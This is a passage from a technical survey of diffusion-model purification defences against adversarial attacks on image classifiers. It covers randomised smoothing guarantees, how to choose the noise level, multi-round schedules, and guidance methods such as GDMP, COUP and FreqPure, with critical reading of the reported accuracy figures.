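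| 0.10 | 0.231 / 23.7% | 0.195 / 34.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.187 / 39.5% | 0.174 / 46.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.185 / 40.2% | 0.200 / 42.6% |

Stronger compression generally goes with higher robust accuracy. The reverse-only column is also the most direct evidence against the idea that forward noise washes out the perturbation, because leaving out that noise raised robust accuracy at every timestep in the table. The timestep still matters without forward noise, because it sets how much noise the denoiser assumes and therefore how strongly the denoiser corrects the image. Xiao and colleagues analyse this situation, and the result fits their account. Yuezhang and Wei warn that gradients may become unreliable at long timesteps, so the figures at 0.30 could be too high.

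The purifier doesn't compress perturbations equally in every direction. Yuezhang and Wei computed how it stretches or shrinks small changes to 50 images. It shrank more than 90% of directions to below a quarter of their length, but it stretched 1.3% of them, or about 40 out of 3,072. PGD tends to find the weakly compressed directions. The average compression rate was 0.80 for failed attacks and 0.99 for successful ones, so the perturbations that matter most pass through almost at full size. The rate for random changes is a useful predictor across samplers, but an 8/255 attack doesn't simply shrink to a quarter of its strength.

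In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how purifiers respond to small random changes. They likewise found that purification rarely restores the original response and more often smooths perturbations into consistent directions.

The explanations are partly compatible. The denoiser removes variation that is unusual in clean images, which appears as compression when the noise is fixed. Fresh noise then makes the remaining weak directions hard to find. The fixed-noise results suggest that at $t^* = 0.1$ the compression accounts for less than half of the robust accuracy that Yuezhang and Wei measured with EOT. How much of the rest is real depends on how well the best attack against fresh noise does.

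### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

Randomness can provide protection that no attack will overcome, as long as the perturbation is small enough. Randomised smoothing is a method for proving this. It adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common label has probability $p_A$, and the next most common has probability $p_B$. As Xiao and colleagues recount, Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

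$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the result. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33.

Moving an image by a distance $r$ also moves its Gaussian cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and the proof relies on the overlap between the old and new clouds. In the worst case, the move lowers the normal quantile of the leading label's probability by $r/\sigma$ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two quantiles meet when $r$ equals $R$. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the two labels have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the guarantee covers perturbations up to an ℓ2 length of 0.58.

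An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, which makes $p_A$ small. Denoised smoothing (Salman et al., 2020) therefore puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) replaced the purpose-built denoiser with an existing diffusion model. In the procedure described in *Beyond Classification* (2025), the system adds the smoothing noise, scales the image by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$, and denoises it from the timestep at which $(1-\alpha(t))/\alpha(t)$ equals the noise variance. For a noise variance of 0.25 and the schedule of DiffPure's CIFAR-10 model, that timestep is about 0.145.

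Carlini and colleagues reported better guarantees than any earlier certified defence for perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. DensePure replaces the denoising step with several random runs of the reverse process and takes a majority vote over their labels. Certified accuracy is the share of images with both a correct label and a guarantee at a given radius. Xiao and colleagues report that DensePure improved it on ImageNet by 7% on average over existing methods. On CIFAR-10, DensePure did about as well as those methods. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second round of smoothing around each purified image and reports higher certified robustness than eight competing methods. *Beyond Classification* extends the evaluation to other visual tasks and to attacks at several noise levels.

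The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single black box. It holds whether the purifier removes the perturbation, compresses it or replaces the image with another of the same class, as long as the labels agree often enough. A better denoiser raises $p_A$, but the guarantee comes from the Gaussian noise added to the input.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against every attack within the radius, apart from a small, controllable chance of error in estimating the probabilities. Measured robust accuracy is instead an upper bound, because a stronger attack can lower it. The certificate applies to the majority vote, so it doesn't protect a system that purifies each image once. It also assumes fresh noise and fails if the attacker knows the draws in advance.

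The guarantee takes a lot of computation and covers only small perturbations. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, noise of 0.25 would certify a radius of only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. A full 8/255 perturbation on CIFAR-10 has a length of 1.74 on the same scale. DiffPure's noise at $t^* = 0.1$ is 0.17 on this scale, so certifying that length would require wrong labels in fewer than one in $10^{24}$ runs. Heavier noise could extend the radius, but it would also remove more of the detail that the classifier needs. DiffPure's ℓ∞ results therefore have no certificate and depend entirely on how well the tests searched for attacks.

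## How much noise should be added?

The diffusion timestep $t^*$ sets the noise level of a diffusion purifier. Researchers choose it by experiment because no theorem specifies its value. The theorems behind DiffPure show only that adding more noise brings clean and attacked images closer together but preserves less content.

### Clean accuracy falls steadily, robust accuracy peaks

Nie and colleagues tested different values of $t^*$ on CIFAR-10 under three kinds of attack. As $t^*$ increased, clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

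Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so it must eventually fall as more noise lowers clean accuracy. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy minus the share of images that the system labels correctly only when they aren't attacked. More noise helps as long as it reduces this share by more than it reduces clean accuracy. When Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy dropped from 91.03% to 89.02%. Under BPDA with EOT at 8/255, the share lost to the attack dropped from 13.6 to 7.6 points, so robust accuracy rose from 77.43% to 81.40%.

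The DiffPure paper is inconsistent about the best timestep. Its discussion gives 0.075 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.1 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 for StAdv, an attack that bends the image by moving pixels slightly. Its results tables use 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2. The tables are probably right and the discussion has swapped the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 values, because the discussion also concludes that the ℓ2 attack disturbs images least, which follows only if that attack needed the smallest timestep. The BPDA results also favour 0.1 over 0.075 for ℓ∞.

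When one setting had to face all three attacks, Nie and colleagues used 0.125.

### What a timestep means in pixel values

The timestep is hard to compare across methods because it sets the noise indirectly, through the model's schedule. For the CIFAR-10 model, $\alpha(t) = e^{-(0.1t + 9.95t^2)}$. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}$ on the model's colour scale from −1 to 1. To express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1, we halve it and divide by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$, which undoes the shrinking of the image:

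$$\sigma_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha(t^*)}{\alpha(t^*)}}$$

The table applies this formula to timesteps that researchers have used or tested. The last three rows assume that the ImageNet and CelebA-HQ models follow the same schedule.

| t* | Where used | Contrast kept | Noise, scale −1 to 1 | Noise, scale 0 to 1 at full contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 97% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
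| 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 95% | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.125 | CIFAR-10, three attacks | 92% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | CIFAR-10, sweep by Lee and Kim | 81% | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 0.15 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 89% | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | CelebA-HQ | 44% | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | CelebA-HQ | 28% | 0.96 | 1.71 |

ADP's initial noise of 0.25, on the scale from 0 to 1, corresponds to a timestep of about 0.145. ADP therefore adds roughly 1.5 times as much noise as DiffPure against the same 8/255 attack.

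A timestep that works well on one dataset may work badly on another, partly because the classification tasks and image sizes differ. Glasses, for example, stay recognizable under more noise than a smile does. A feature that covers a given fraction of the picture spans 64 times as many pixels at 256 by 256 as at 32 by 32, so averaging over it reduces the noise eight times as much. But a larger image also gives an attacker more values to change. By the measure used earlier, a full 8/255 perturbation on CIFAR-10 shifts the noised image by about 10 noise standard deviations at $t^* = 0.1$. On a 256-by-256 ImageNet picture, a full 4/255 perturbation shifts it by about 27 at $t^* = 0.15$, so the larger timestep only partly offsets the larger image size.

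### How to choose a level

Lee and Kim point out that it is impossible in general to validate these settings properly, because a diffusion model trains without attacked images. Anyone who tunes $t^*$ has to pick an attack to tune against, and the resulting value depends on that choice.

A reasonable way to choose $t^*$ starts by fixing the classifier, the sampler, the number of denoising steps, the number of purified copies to average, and the attacker's budget. The tester then sets aside images that the final evaluation won't use, runs the purifier on them at perhaps eight values of $t^*$ between 0.025 and 0.3, and plots clean and robust accuracy against $t^*$. An attack that takes little compute is enough to find the rough shape of the curves. Around the apparent peak, the tester repeats the measurements with a strong adaptive attack that takes gradients through the purifier and averages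 them over many runs. Each timestep needs its own attack, since a perturbation made for $t^* = 0.1$ may work poorly at 0.2. The final choice depends on how much clean accuracy the operator will give up. With 512 images, a difference of a point or two between neighbouring timesteps is too small to show which is better.

If the same images are used to choose the noise level and to report accuracy, the reported accuracy will be too high on average, because it is the highest of eight measurements that each contain random error. The choice also requires a strong attack, since a weak one can put the peak in accuracy at the wrong noise level. For example, if the attacker targets only the classifier, a little noise repairs nearly every image and any more just lowers clean accuracy, so the test favours too little noise.

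Other weak tests may be biased in the opposite direction. Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack and PGD with EOT on the same purifier and found that the gap between the results widened as they added noise. AutoAttack therefore overestimated robustness most at high noise levels.

Their own sweep used PGD with EOT at 8/255 and between 30 and 300 forward steps out of 1,000, which corresponds to $t^*$ from 0.03 to 0.3. Robust accuracy peaked near 200 steps, twice the level Nie and colleagues had chosen. Going from 100 to 200 steps raised it from 44.77% to 50.43% with the random DDPM sampler and from 37.15% to 51.29% with the deterministic DDIM sampler. DDPM was more robust at low noise and DDIM at high noise, so the sampler has to stay fixed during tuning.

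These purifiers took only five denoising steps, compared with about 100 in DiffPure, so the peak at 0.2 may not hold exactly for DiffPure. But Yuezhang and Wei's results with fixed random draws also improved up to about 0.2 and then levelled off. DiffPure's 0.1 looks like a compromise to protect clean accuracy, and more noise would probably have made DiffPure more robust.

Averaging over several purified copies of each image reduces the clean accuracy lost at higher noise levels. At 200 forward steps, Lee and Kim gained 8.17 points of clean accuracy by combining 40 purified copies of each image, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. A sweep over noise levels with one copy per image therefore overstates how much clean accuracy a system with averaging would lose.

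### Varying the level from run to run or image to image

Drawing $t^*$ at random for each run didn't clearly improve DiffPure's robust accuracy. EOT averages over the random $t^*$ just as it does over the noise. Nie and colleagues tried a narrower range, which gives noise between 0.14 and 0.20 in pixel values, and a wider one, which gives noise between 0.13 and 0.21. Clean accuracy fell from 89.02% to 88.86% with the narrower range and to 88.04% with the wider one.

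A more targeted idea is to give each image the amount of noise it needs. Sample-specific Score-aware Noise Injection (SSNI), the method in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), starts with a shared level $t^*$ and adjusts it for each image:

$$t(x) = f\big(\|s_\theta(x,t^S)\|,\; t^*\big)$$

Here $s_\theta(x,t^S)$ is a pretrained network's score at a fixed reference noise level $t^S$, and $f$ is a reweighting function. A score with a large norm means the image lies far from typical clean ones. The purifier treats such an image as more likely to carry a perturbation and adds more noise to it. It adds less to an ordinary image, which therefore keeps more of its detail.

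This works well if perturbations point in directions where clean images hardly vary. Suppose clean values have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction and the attacker shifts an image by 0.03. The score in that direction then has a magnitude of about 300, compared with about 100 for a typical clean image. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift changes the score by only 3, compared with a typical magnitude of 10 for clean images. The score therefore helps detect the perturbations that denoising removes most easily, but it may not reveal those that survive denoising.

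SSNI's adjustment uses the length of the score, as ADP's detector did. An attacker could evade that detector by keeping the score short, and SSNI could have a similar weakness. A convincing test would use an attack that tries to fool the classifier and shorten the score at the same time.

In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a network that predicts a noise direction for each recording and mixes it with Gaussian noise. They had found that adding noise without removing it afterwards protected a speaker-verification system almost as well as full diffusion purification. This may not hold for image classifiers, which usually perform poorly on noisy inputs.

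### Several rounds with increasing noise

A purifier can also repeat the cycle of noising and denoising. Lee and Kim tried this with 100 forward steps per round. Robust accuracy rose with each added round, while clean accuracy fell. They then varied the amount of noise between rounds and found that small amounts in the first few rounds worked best.

The gradual schedule for CIFAR-10 has eight rounds: four with 30 forward steps, two with 50 and two with 125. In pixel values, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the first four rounds, 0.09 in the next two and 0.21 in the last two. The last two rounds use 200 steps each on ImageNet and 80 each on SVHN. Each round takes as many denoising steps as forward steps, and the system averages ten runs. One CIFAR-10 image therefore needs 470 network calls per run, or 4,700 in total.

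The table compares this schedule with DiffPure under PGD with EOT. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | DiffPure | Gradual schedule |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 90.07% / 46.84% | 90.16% / 55.82% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.41% / 79.45% | 90.16% / 83.59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 71.48% / 38.71% | 70.74% / 42.15% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 97.85% / 34.30% | 95.55% / 49.65% |

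The SVHN row is the most informative about noise. DiffPure used $t^* = 0.075$ on SVHN, equivalent to 75 forward steps, and the gradual schedule never exceeds 80 in a single round. Because these peak levels are so close, most of the gradual schedule's 15-point gain must come from repetition. Lee and Kim offer no theory for this. Perhaps each light round shrinks the perturbation a little before the heavy rounds add enough noise to risk changing the image's class.

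Some of the gain may instead arise because the gradual schedule is harder to test. An attack through all eight full rounds would need too much memory, so Lee and Kim computed their attacks through shortened versions of the purifier. The most effective of the six they tried on CIFAR-10 had three rounds and used seven network calls instead of 470. Against DiffPure, they used 20 calls instead of 100. When they cut that to 10 and then to 4, DiffPure's measured accuracy rose from 46.84% to 50.12% and 62.93%, so attacking through too short a version can badly overstate robustness. However, a 20-call version did no better against the gradual schedule, leaving 56.80% accuracy. None of the six ran more than four of the eight rounds, and an attack through all eight might lower accuracy further.

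### Much more noise, with a pull back to the input

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) argue in *NADD* that purifiers use too little noise because their designers want to avoid putting the purified image in the wrong class. The paper calls this "purification error" and illustrates it with values clustered around 1 and −1. Noise can push a value from the cluster around 1 so far that denoising moves it to the cluster around −1. If the clusters are narrow and the denoiser is deterministic, this happens whenever the noise pushes the value below zero. At a noise level of 0.34, which is DiffPure's usual level on this scale, the chance is 0.2%. It rises to 16% at a level of 1 and 48% at a level of 16.

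NADD nevertheless adds noise of 16 on CIFAR-10. It prevents the error by mixing a copy of the input back in after each denoising step:

$$\hat{x}_i = (1-w_i)\,\tilde{x}_i + w_i\,(x_a + u), \qquad w_i = \Big(\frac{t_i-t_1}{t_N}\Big)^{\beta}$$

In this rearranged form of their update, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step and $x_a$ is the input. The noise level $t_i$ at step $i$ ranges from a minimum of $t_1$ to a maximum of $t_N$. The random offset $u$, whose length is between 0.75 and 1, places the target on a ring around the input, because aiming at the input itself would restore the perturbation. The mixing stops when the noise level falls to 0.585, and the remaining steps only denoise. Guidance, another remedy for lost content, also pulls the image towards the input.

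The published settings suggest that the heavy noise has less effect than its size implies. With $\beta = 0.03$, the weight $w_i$ stays above 0.86 until the mixing stops, even if $t_N$ is 80, a usual maximum for this kind of model. Each step therefore replaces at least 86% of the current image with the target, and after five steps the original noise of 16 would fall below 0.001. The offset is also shorter than a full 8/255 perturbation, whose length is 1.74 or 3.48 depending on the colour scale. When the mixing stops, the image should therefore be close to the attacked input, with most of the perturbation still in it. The remaining steps have to remove that perturbation, starting from a noise level equivalent to $t^*$ of about 0.17.

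Several of Nguyen and colleagues' findings fit this reading. Without the early stop, robust accuracy was close to zero. Raising the stopping level lowered clean accuracy, as raising $t^*$ does in DiffPure, but the amount of forward noise hardly affected it. NADD could also reconstruct a photograph of a panda from noise of 16, at which an ordinary diffusion model lost the panda's recognisable structure, because the input supplies the missing content.

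Robust accuracy rose with the forward noise up to 16, especially under ℓ∞ attacks. This finding doesn't fit so well, because noise that is gone before the final denoising can't hide a perturbation at that step. The extra steps may have made the attacker's gradients worse, or the implementation may differ from the formulas.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, NADD had 90.22% clean accuracy and 59.52% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 90.16% and 55.82% for the gradual schedule. The gap of 3.7 points in robust accuracy is modest for tests on 512 images. On ImageNet, where NADD adds noise of only 2, Nguyen and colleagues claim a record robust accuracy of 44.23% under AutoAttack. They compare it with 42.15% for the gradual schedule and 38.71% for DiffPure, but Lee and Kim measured those two figures under PGD with EOT. Switching from AutoAttack to PGD with EOT lowered NADD's robust accuracy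 on CIFAR-10 from 71.09% to 59.52%, so the ImageNet record could disappear if all three methods were tested with the same attack.

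## Can guidance keep the image's content while the perturbation goes?

Guidance adds a term to each denoising step that steers the image towards content the purifier should keep. Without guidance, the input affects the reverse process only through the noised image it starts from. The more noise that image contains, the more likely denoising is to produce a convincing image of another class.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports DiffPure's results on ImageNet at three noise levels, under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Raising the noise level $t^*$ from 0.2 to 0.3 increased robust accuracy from 40.63% to 48.24% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. At 0.4, clean accuracy fell by another 11 points and robust accuracy fell to 41.67%. If guidance could preserve the image's content, a purifier could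 use the heavier noise without this loss.

### From Bayes' rule to an extra gradient

Let $c$ be the information that guides the process, such as a label or another image. The purifier should draw images that are probable given $c$. By Bayes' rule, the density of such images at noise level $t$ is

$$p(x_t\mid c) = \frac{p(x_t)\,p(c\mid x_t)}{p(c)}$$

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image removes $p(c)$, just as it removed the constant $Z$ from the energy-based model:

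$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c) = \nabla\log p(x_t) + \nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

The first term is the ordinary score, which the diffusion model already provides, and the second is the guidance. An existing model can therefore use the guidance without retraining.

An unguided reverse step draws the next image $z$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Over such a short step, $\log p(c\mid z)$ is close to a straight line with slope $g$. Adding it to the logarithm of the Gaussian gives

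$$-\frac{\|z-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + g\cdot z = -\frac{\|z-(\mu+\sigma^2 g)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

This is a Gaussian with the same variance and its mean shifted by $\sigma^2 g$. A guided step is therefore an ordinary step plus this small shift, which designers usually multiply by an adjustable weight. Nobody knows $p(c\mid x_t)$ exactly, and the methods differ mainly in what they substitute for it.

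### Pulling towards the attacked image

The attacked image is itself a good guide to the content, because it differs from the clean one by only a few colour levels. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, built a purifier called GDMP on this idea. They chose a simple formula for the unknown probability:

$$p(x_a\mid x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(-s\,D(x_t,\,x_a^t)\big)$$

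Here $x_a^t$ is the attacked image with noise added to level $t$, so $D$ compares two equally noisy images. The distance $D$ is either the mean squared error or the negative of SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. Each reverse step shifts the image by $-s\sigma^2\nabla D$, which brings it slightly closer to $x_a^t$.

The guide also contains the perturbation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a pull would restore it. Their answer is to change the weight as denoising proceeds:

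$$s_t = a\cdot\frac{3\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}}{\gamma\sqrt{\alpha(t)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the ℓ∞ budget and $a$ is a constant they tune by hand. The fraction compares the noise in the guide with the largest possible perturbation. Early in denoising, the noise submerges the perturbation, so they consider a strong pull safe. Later the perturbation shows through and the pull has to be weak. On their CIFAR-10 schedule, the weight at step 36 is about three times the weight at step 10. Since $\sigma^2$ also shrinks, the push for a given distance is eight or nine times as strong at step 36.

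This answer works better for a single step than for the whole process. If each step uses a fresh noisy copy of the input, the noise partly averages out over the steps, but the perturbation stays the same. *MimicDiffusion* (2023) similarly objects that the gradient of the guidance term includes the perturbation and so pushes the image in the wrong direction.

A squared distance also can't separate content from perturbation within one direction. In the earlier example of an image with one value, clean values have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Suppose an attack changes a clean value of 0.60 to 0.63, and the purifier starts from pure noise, guided by a factor of $\exp(-(x-0.63)^2/0.02)$. The result averages 0.565, which keeps half of the content's offset from the mean and half of the perturbation. Guidance helps only if the perturbation and the content lie in different directions and clean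 images vary much less in the perturbation's direction. Xiao and colleagues found the same balance in denoising without guidance, so in this simple case pulling towards the input has the same effect as adding less noise.

According to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), the remedy in *MimicDiffusion* is guidance based on Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the sample and the input. The gradient of this distance contains only the sign of each difference. Wherever the sample differs from the input by more than the size of the perturbation, the attacked image therefore gives the same gradient as the clean image would. This advantage disappears once the sample gets close to the input. Pei and colleagues list the method at 62.25% clean and 51.14% robust accuracy on ImageNet, under the same attack they list for DiffPure. Its clean accuracy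 is more than 10 points below DiffPure's at $t^* = 0.3$, which is poor for a method meant to keep the image's content.

### What input guidance gained

GDMP repeatedly adds a little noise to the image and removes it. Wang and colleagues used four rounds of 36 steps against PGD on the classifier alone, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The noise in each round has a standard deviation of about 0.06 in pixel values, roughly twice the attack budget. Robust accuracy was 88.74% without guidance, 90.06% with squared-error guidance and 90.10% with SSIM guidance. The gain of 1.3 points is small, though probably real on the full test set. Guidance made more difference in runs with more steps, where it kept accuracy from falling.

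Clean accuracy is little help in comparing the three versions, because the paper reports 93.5% for all of them and for a different setting, two 50-step rounds. In that setting, GDMP had 79.57% accuracy under 100 steps of BPDA with EOT and 87.44% under SPSA. The paper reports no unguided result for either attack.

On ImageNet, GDMP with a ResNet-50 had 70.17% clean accuracy and 68.78% under a PGD attack on the classifier alone at 4/255. With a larger classifier, clean accuracy was 73.71%, and BPDA lowered it only to 68.8% at 16/255, four times the usual budget. Such a small drop at that budget more likely reflects a weak attack than a strong defence. The appendix reports 67.77% for the unguided purifier under PGD but does not name the classifier or the budget. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* criticises guided methods for lacking basic evaluation, which seems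 fair.

In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, Wu, Ye and Gu (2022) rely entirely on guidance to keep the image's content. Their purifier starts from pure Gaussian noise because they worry that even a heavily noised copy of the attacked image carries traces of the attack. At every step, it draws a fresh noisy copy of the input and moves the sample towards it, using squared error and a weight of the same form as GDMP's. They avoid measuring distance with a neural network's features because an attacker could target that network too.

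On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this purifier had 91.40% clean accuracy and 89.62% under PGD on the classifier alone, about the same robust accuracy as GDMP. In Wu and colleagues' ablation with an ℓ2 attack, robust accuracy was 79.54% starting from the noised image without guidance, 83.68% with guidance added, and 91.89% starting from pure noise with guidance. They write that this surprised them. They give the ℓ2 budget as 8/255, about a sixteenth of the usual 0.5. If that is right, the attack can't have done much damage, and the figures mostly show how much content each version preserves.

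Another of their tests shows how much the method depends on guidance. As they reduced the randomness of the reverse process, accuracy fell from 91.41% to 10.03%, which they attribute to less random models being more fragile under PGD. The update formula suggests a simpler cause. The guidance shift is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so a deterministic sampler, with $\sigma = 0$, has no guidance. Starting from pure noise, it would produce an image unrelated to the input, and the classifier would do no better than guessing among ten classes, which gives 10% accuracy.

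### Raising the classifier's confidence

Keeping the pixels close to the input isn't strictly necessary, since the defence only needs the right label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, use the classifier as the guide. Their method, COUP, replaces the score in the reverse process with

$$s_\theta(x,t) + \lambda\,\nabla_x\log\max_y \hat{p}(y\mid x)$$

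where $\hat{p}(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$. The extra term moves the image away from the decision boundary, where a small random step could change its label. Zhang and colleagues also object to input guidance because it can keep an image from leaving the region where the attack works.

Robust accuracy was highest with $\lambda = 1$. If all classes are equally common, $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)$, so this setting steers the image towards typical members of whichever class currently has the highest predicted probability.

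COUP also skips the forward noise and starts denoising from the attacked image. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Attack and budget | DiffPure | COUP |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 89.02% / 70.64% | 90.04% / 73.05% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.03% / 78.58% | 92.58% / 83.13% |
| BPDA with EOT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 89.02% / 81.40% | 90.04% / 83.20% |

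Part of COUP's lead over DiffPure may come from leaving out the forward noise. In COUP's tests, the reverse process alone was more robust than DiffPure. Yuezhang and Wei found the same with fixed random draws. COUP without guidance is therefore a fairer baseline. With a faster version of COUP on CIFAR-100, guidance raised accuracy from 38.67% to 40.55% under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants at 8/255. With 512 test images, this difference is within sampling error. The AutoAttack results also depend on adjoint gradients, which had overstated DiffPure's robustness.

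In the same paper, GDMP scored 76.22% under BPDA with EOT, about five points below DiffPure, which uses no guidance. The two methods use different amounts of noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, but it provides no evidence that input guidance outperforms DiffPure.

### When the classifier is already misled

COUP raises the probability of the classifier's top label, whether or not it is correct. If an attack has made the classifier label a cat as a dog, the guidance at first pushes the image towards dogs. Zhang and colleagues argue that classifiers are more reliable where training images are dense, so denoising should move the image to where the guidance is reliable. This might work if denoising corrects the label before the guidance has pushed the image too far towards the wrong class.

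They tested guidance from an unreliable classifier on a one-dimensional problem with two classes, centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with standard deviation 1. Each run started at 0.2, on the correct side of the boundary at zero, and they counted how often it ended on the wrong side. To imitate a vulnerable classifier, they added a rapid wave to its probability formula. At their noise level of 1, the wave changes the probability by less than one percentage point near the starting value, but changes the slope of its logarithm by up to three times the correct slope. Guidance helped when there was little or no such noise but became untrustworthy at high noise levels, and they conclude that $\lambda$ has to match the classifier's reliability.

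This test is too easy for COUP. The wave reverses direction every few hundredths, so its errors largely cancel as the value moves, and the run starts with the right label. If an attacker moved the value from 0.2 to −0.1, the guidance would point steadily towards the wrong class.

They also examined 14 CIFAR-10 images that had defeated the unguided version. With guidance, the classifier's confidence in the true label rose quickly at the start, and it ended up classifying the images correctly. Without guidance, that confidence had collapsed only after about 90 denoising steps, so the classifier was probably not misled at the outset. The attack had also targeted the unguided purifier. These cases support the claim that guidance prevents a late loss of detail, but they don't show that it can recover from a wrong label. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024)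 addresses this weakness with a method that takes its guidance from a robust classifier instead.

### Contrasting an image with its neighbours

Image generators often take a label or a text description as their condition. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance*, point out that a purifier has neither. Their guide compares the images in a batch with one another instead, through the loss

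$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp\big(F(x)\cdot F(x^+)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(F(x)\cdot F(x_k)/\kappa\big)}$$

where $F$ is a network that extracts features and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar images. The positive example $x^+$ can be the same image one denoising step earlier, and the images $x_k$ are the others in the batch. Lowering the loss keeps the image's features close to their earlier values and pushes them away from those of the other images. Some of those will belong to the same class, so Bai and colleagues also use a version of the loss that corrects for this.

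Their theory uses two classes with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If $F$ measures how far an image lies along $\mu$, the guidance pushes the image further to the side it is already on. In their example, the attack changes only the random part of the image, so the image stays on the correct side and the guidance helps. If a perturbation were strong enough to move the image to the other side, the guidance would push it further towards the wrong class, as with COUP.

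The results in the next table are for a budget of 8/255, again with clean accuracy first. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Dataset and attack | Without guidance | Contrastive guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 89.02% / 70.64% | 91.41% / 82.81% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 62.50% / 8.60% | 57.82% / 24.22% |
| GTSRB, AutoAttack | 77.35% / 42.19% | 78.91% / 69.53% |
| GTSRB, BPDA with EOT | 80.00% / 61.43% | 80.00% / 61.25% |

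The CIFAR-100 accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 128, which suggests a very small test set. The 16-point gain in robust accuracy is still too large to be chance, but clean accuracy fell by nearly five points, so guidance didn't preserve content on this dataset.

The traffic-sign results give a stronger reason for doubt. Guidance appears to add 27 points under AutoAttack but adds nothing under BPDA. BPDA is the cruder attack, yet it lowers the guided purifier's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, as in the IGEBM and JEM tests, so AutoAttack's gradients were probably poor for this purifier. On CIFAR-10, Pei and colleagues list the same method at 77.08% under AutoAttack and 49.22% under PGD with EOT, using only half the usual attack steps for the latter. Lee and Kim had measured 46.84% for DiffPure under the full attack, so little remains of the guided method's 12-point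 lead in the table.

### Keeping the low frequencies

An image can be written as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. The discrete Fourier transform gives each wave an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Pei and colleagues compared clean and attacked images across several classifiers and attacks, and found that perturbations tend to damage both amplitude and phase more at higher frequencies. Forward noise disturbs all frequencies, so they argue that ordinary purification damages low-frequency content that the attack barely changed.

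Their purifier, FreqPure, restores this content directly, without a guidance gradient. At each reverse step it does the following:

1. It estimates the clean image from the current noisy one and splits the estimate into amplitudes and phases.
2. It replaces the low-frequency amplitudes with those of the attacked image.
3. It limits each low-frequency phase to a set range around the attacked image's phase.
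4. It recombines the waves and uses the result to draw the next, less noisy image.

The phases are restricted to a range, not copied exactly, because attacks disturb them at every frequency and an exact copy would preserve some of the perturbation. The diffusion model supplies the high frequencies.

The ablation on CIFAR-10 used AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
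|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 91.79% | 71.68% |
| Amplitude only | 89.07% | 77.35% |
| Phase only | 91.41% | 76.17% |
| Both | 92.19% | 77.35% |

Copying amplitudes alone lowers clean accuracy by almost three points, possibly because the copied amplitudes don't fit the newly generated phases. With both changes, robust accuracy rises by 5.7 points and clean accuracy stays almost the same. These results are better evidence for preserving content than the CIFAR-100 results of COUP or contrastive guidance, although AutoAttack is a weak test for diffusion purifiers.

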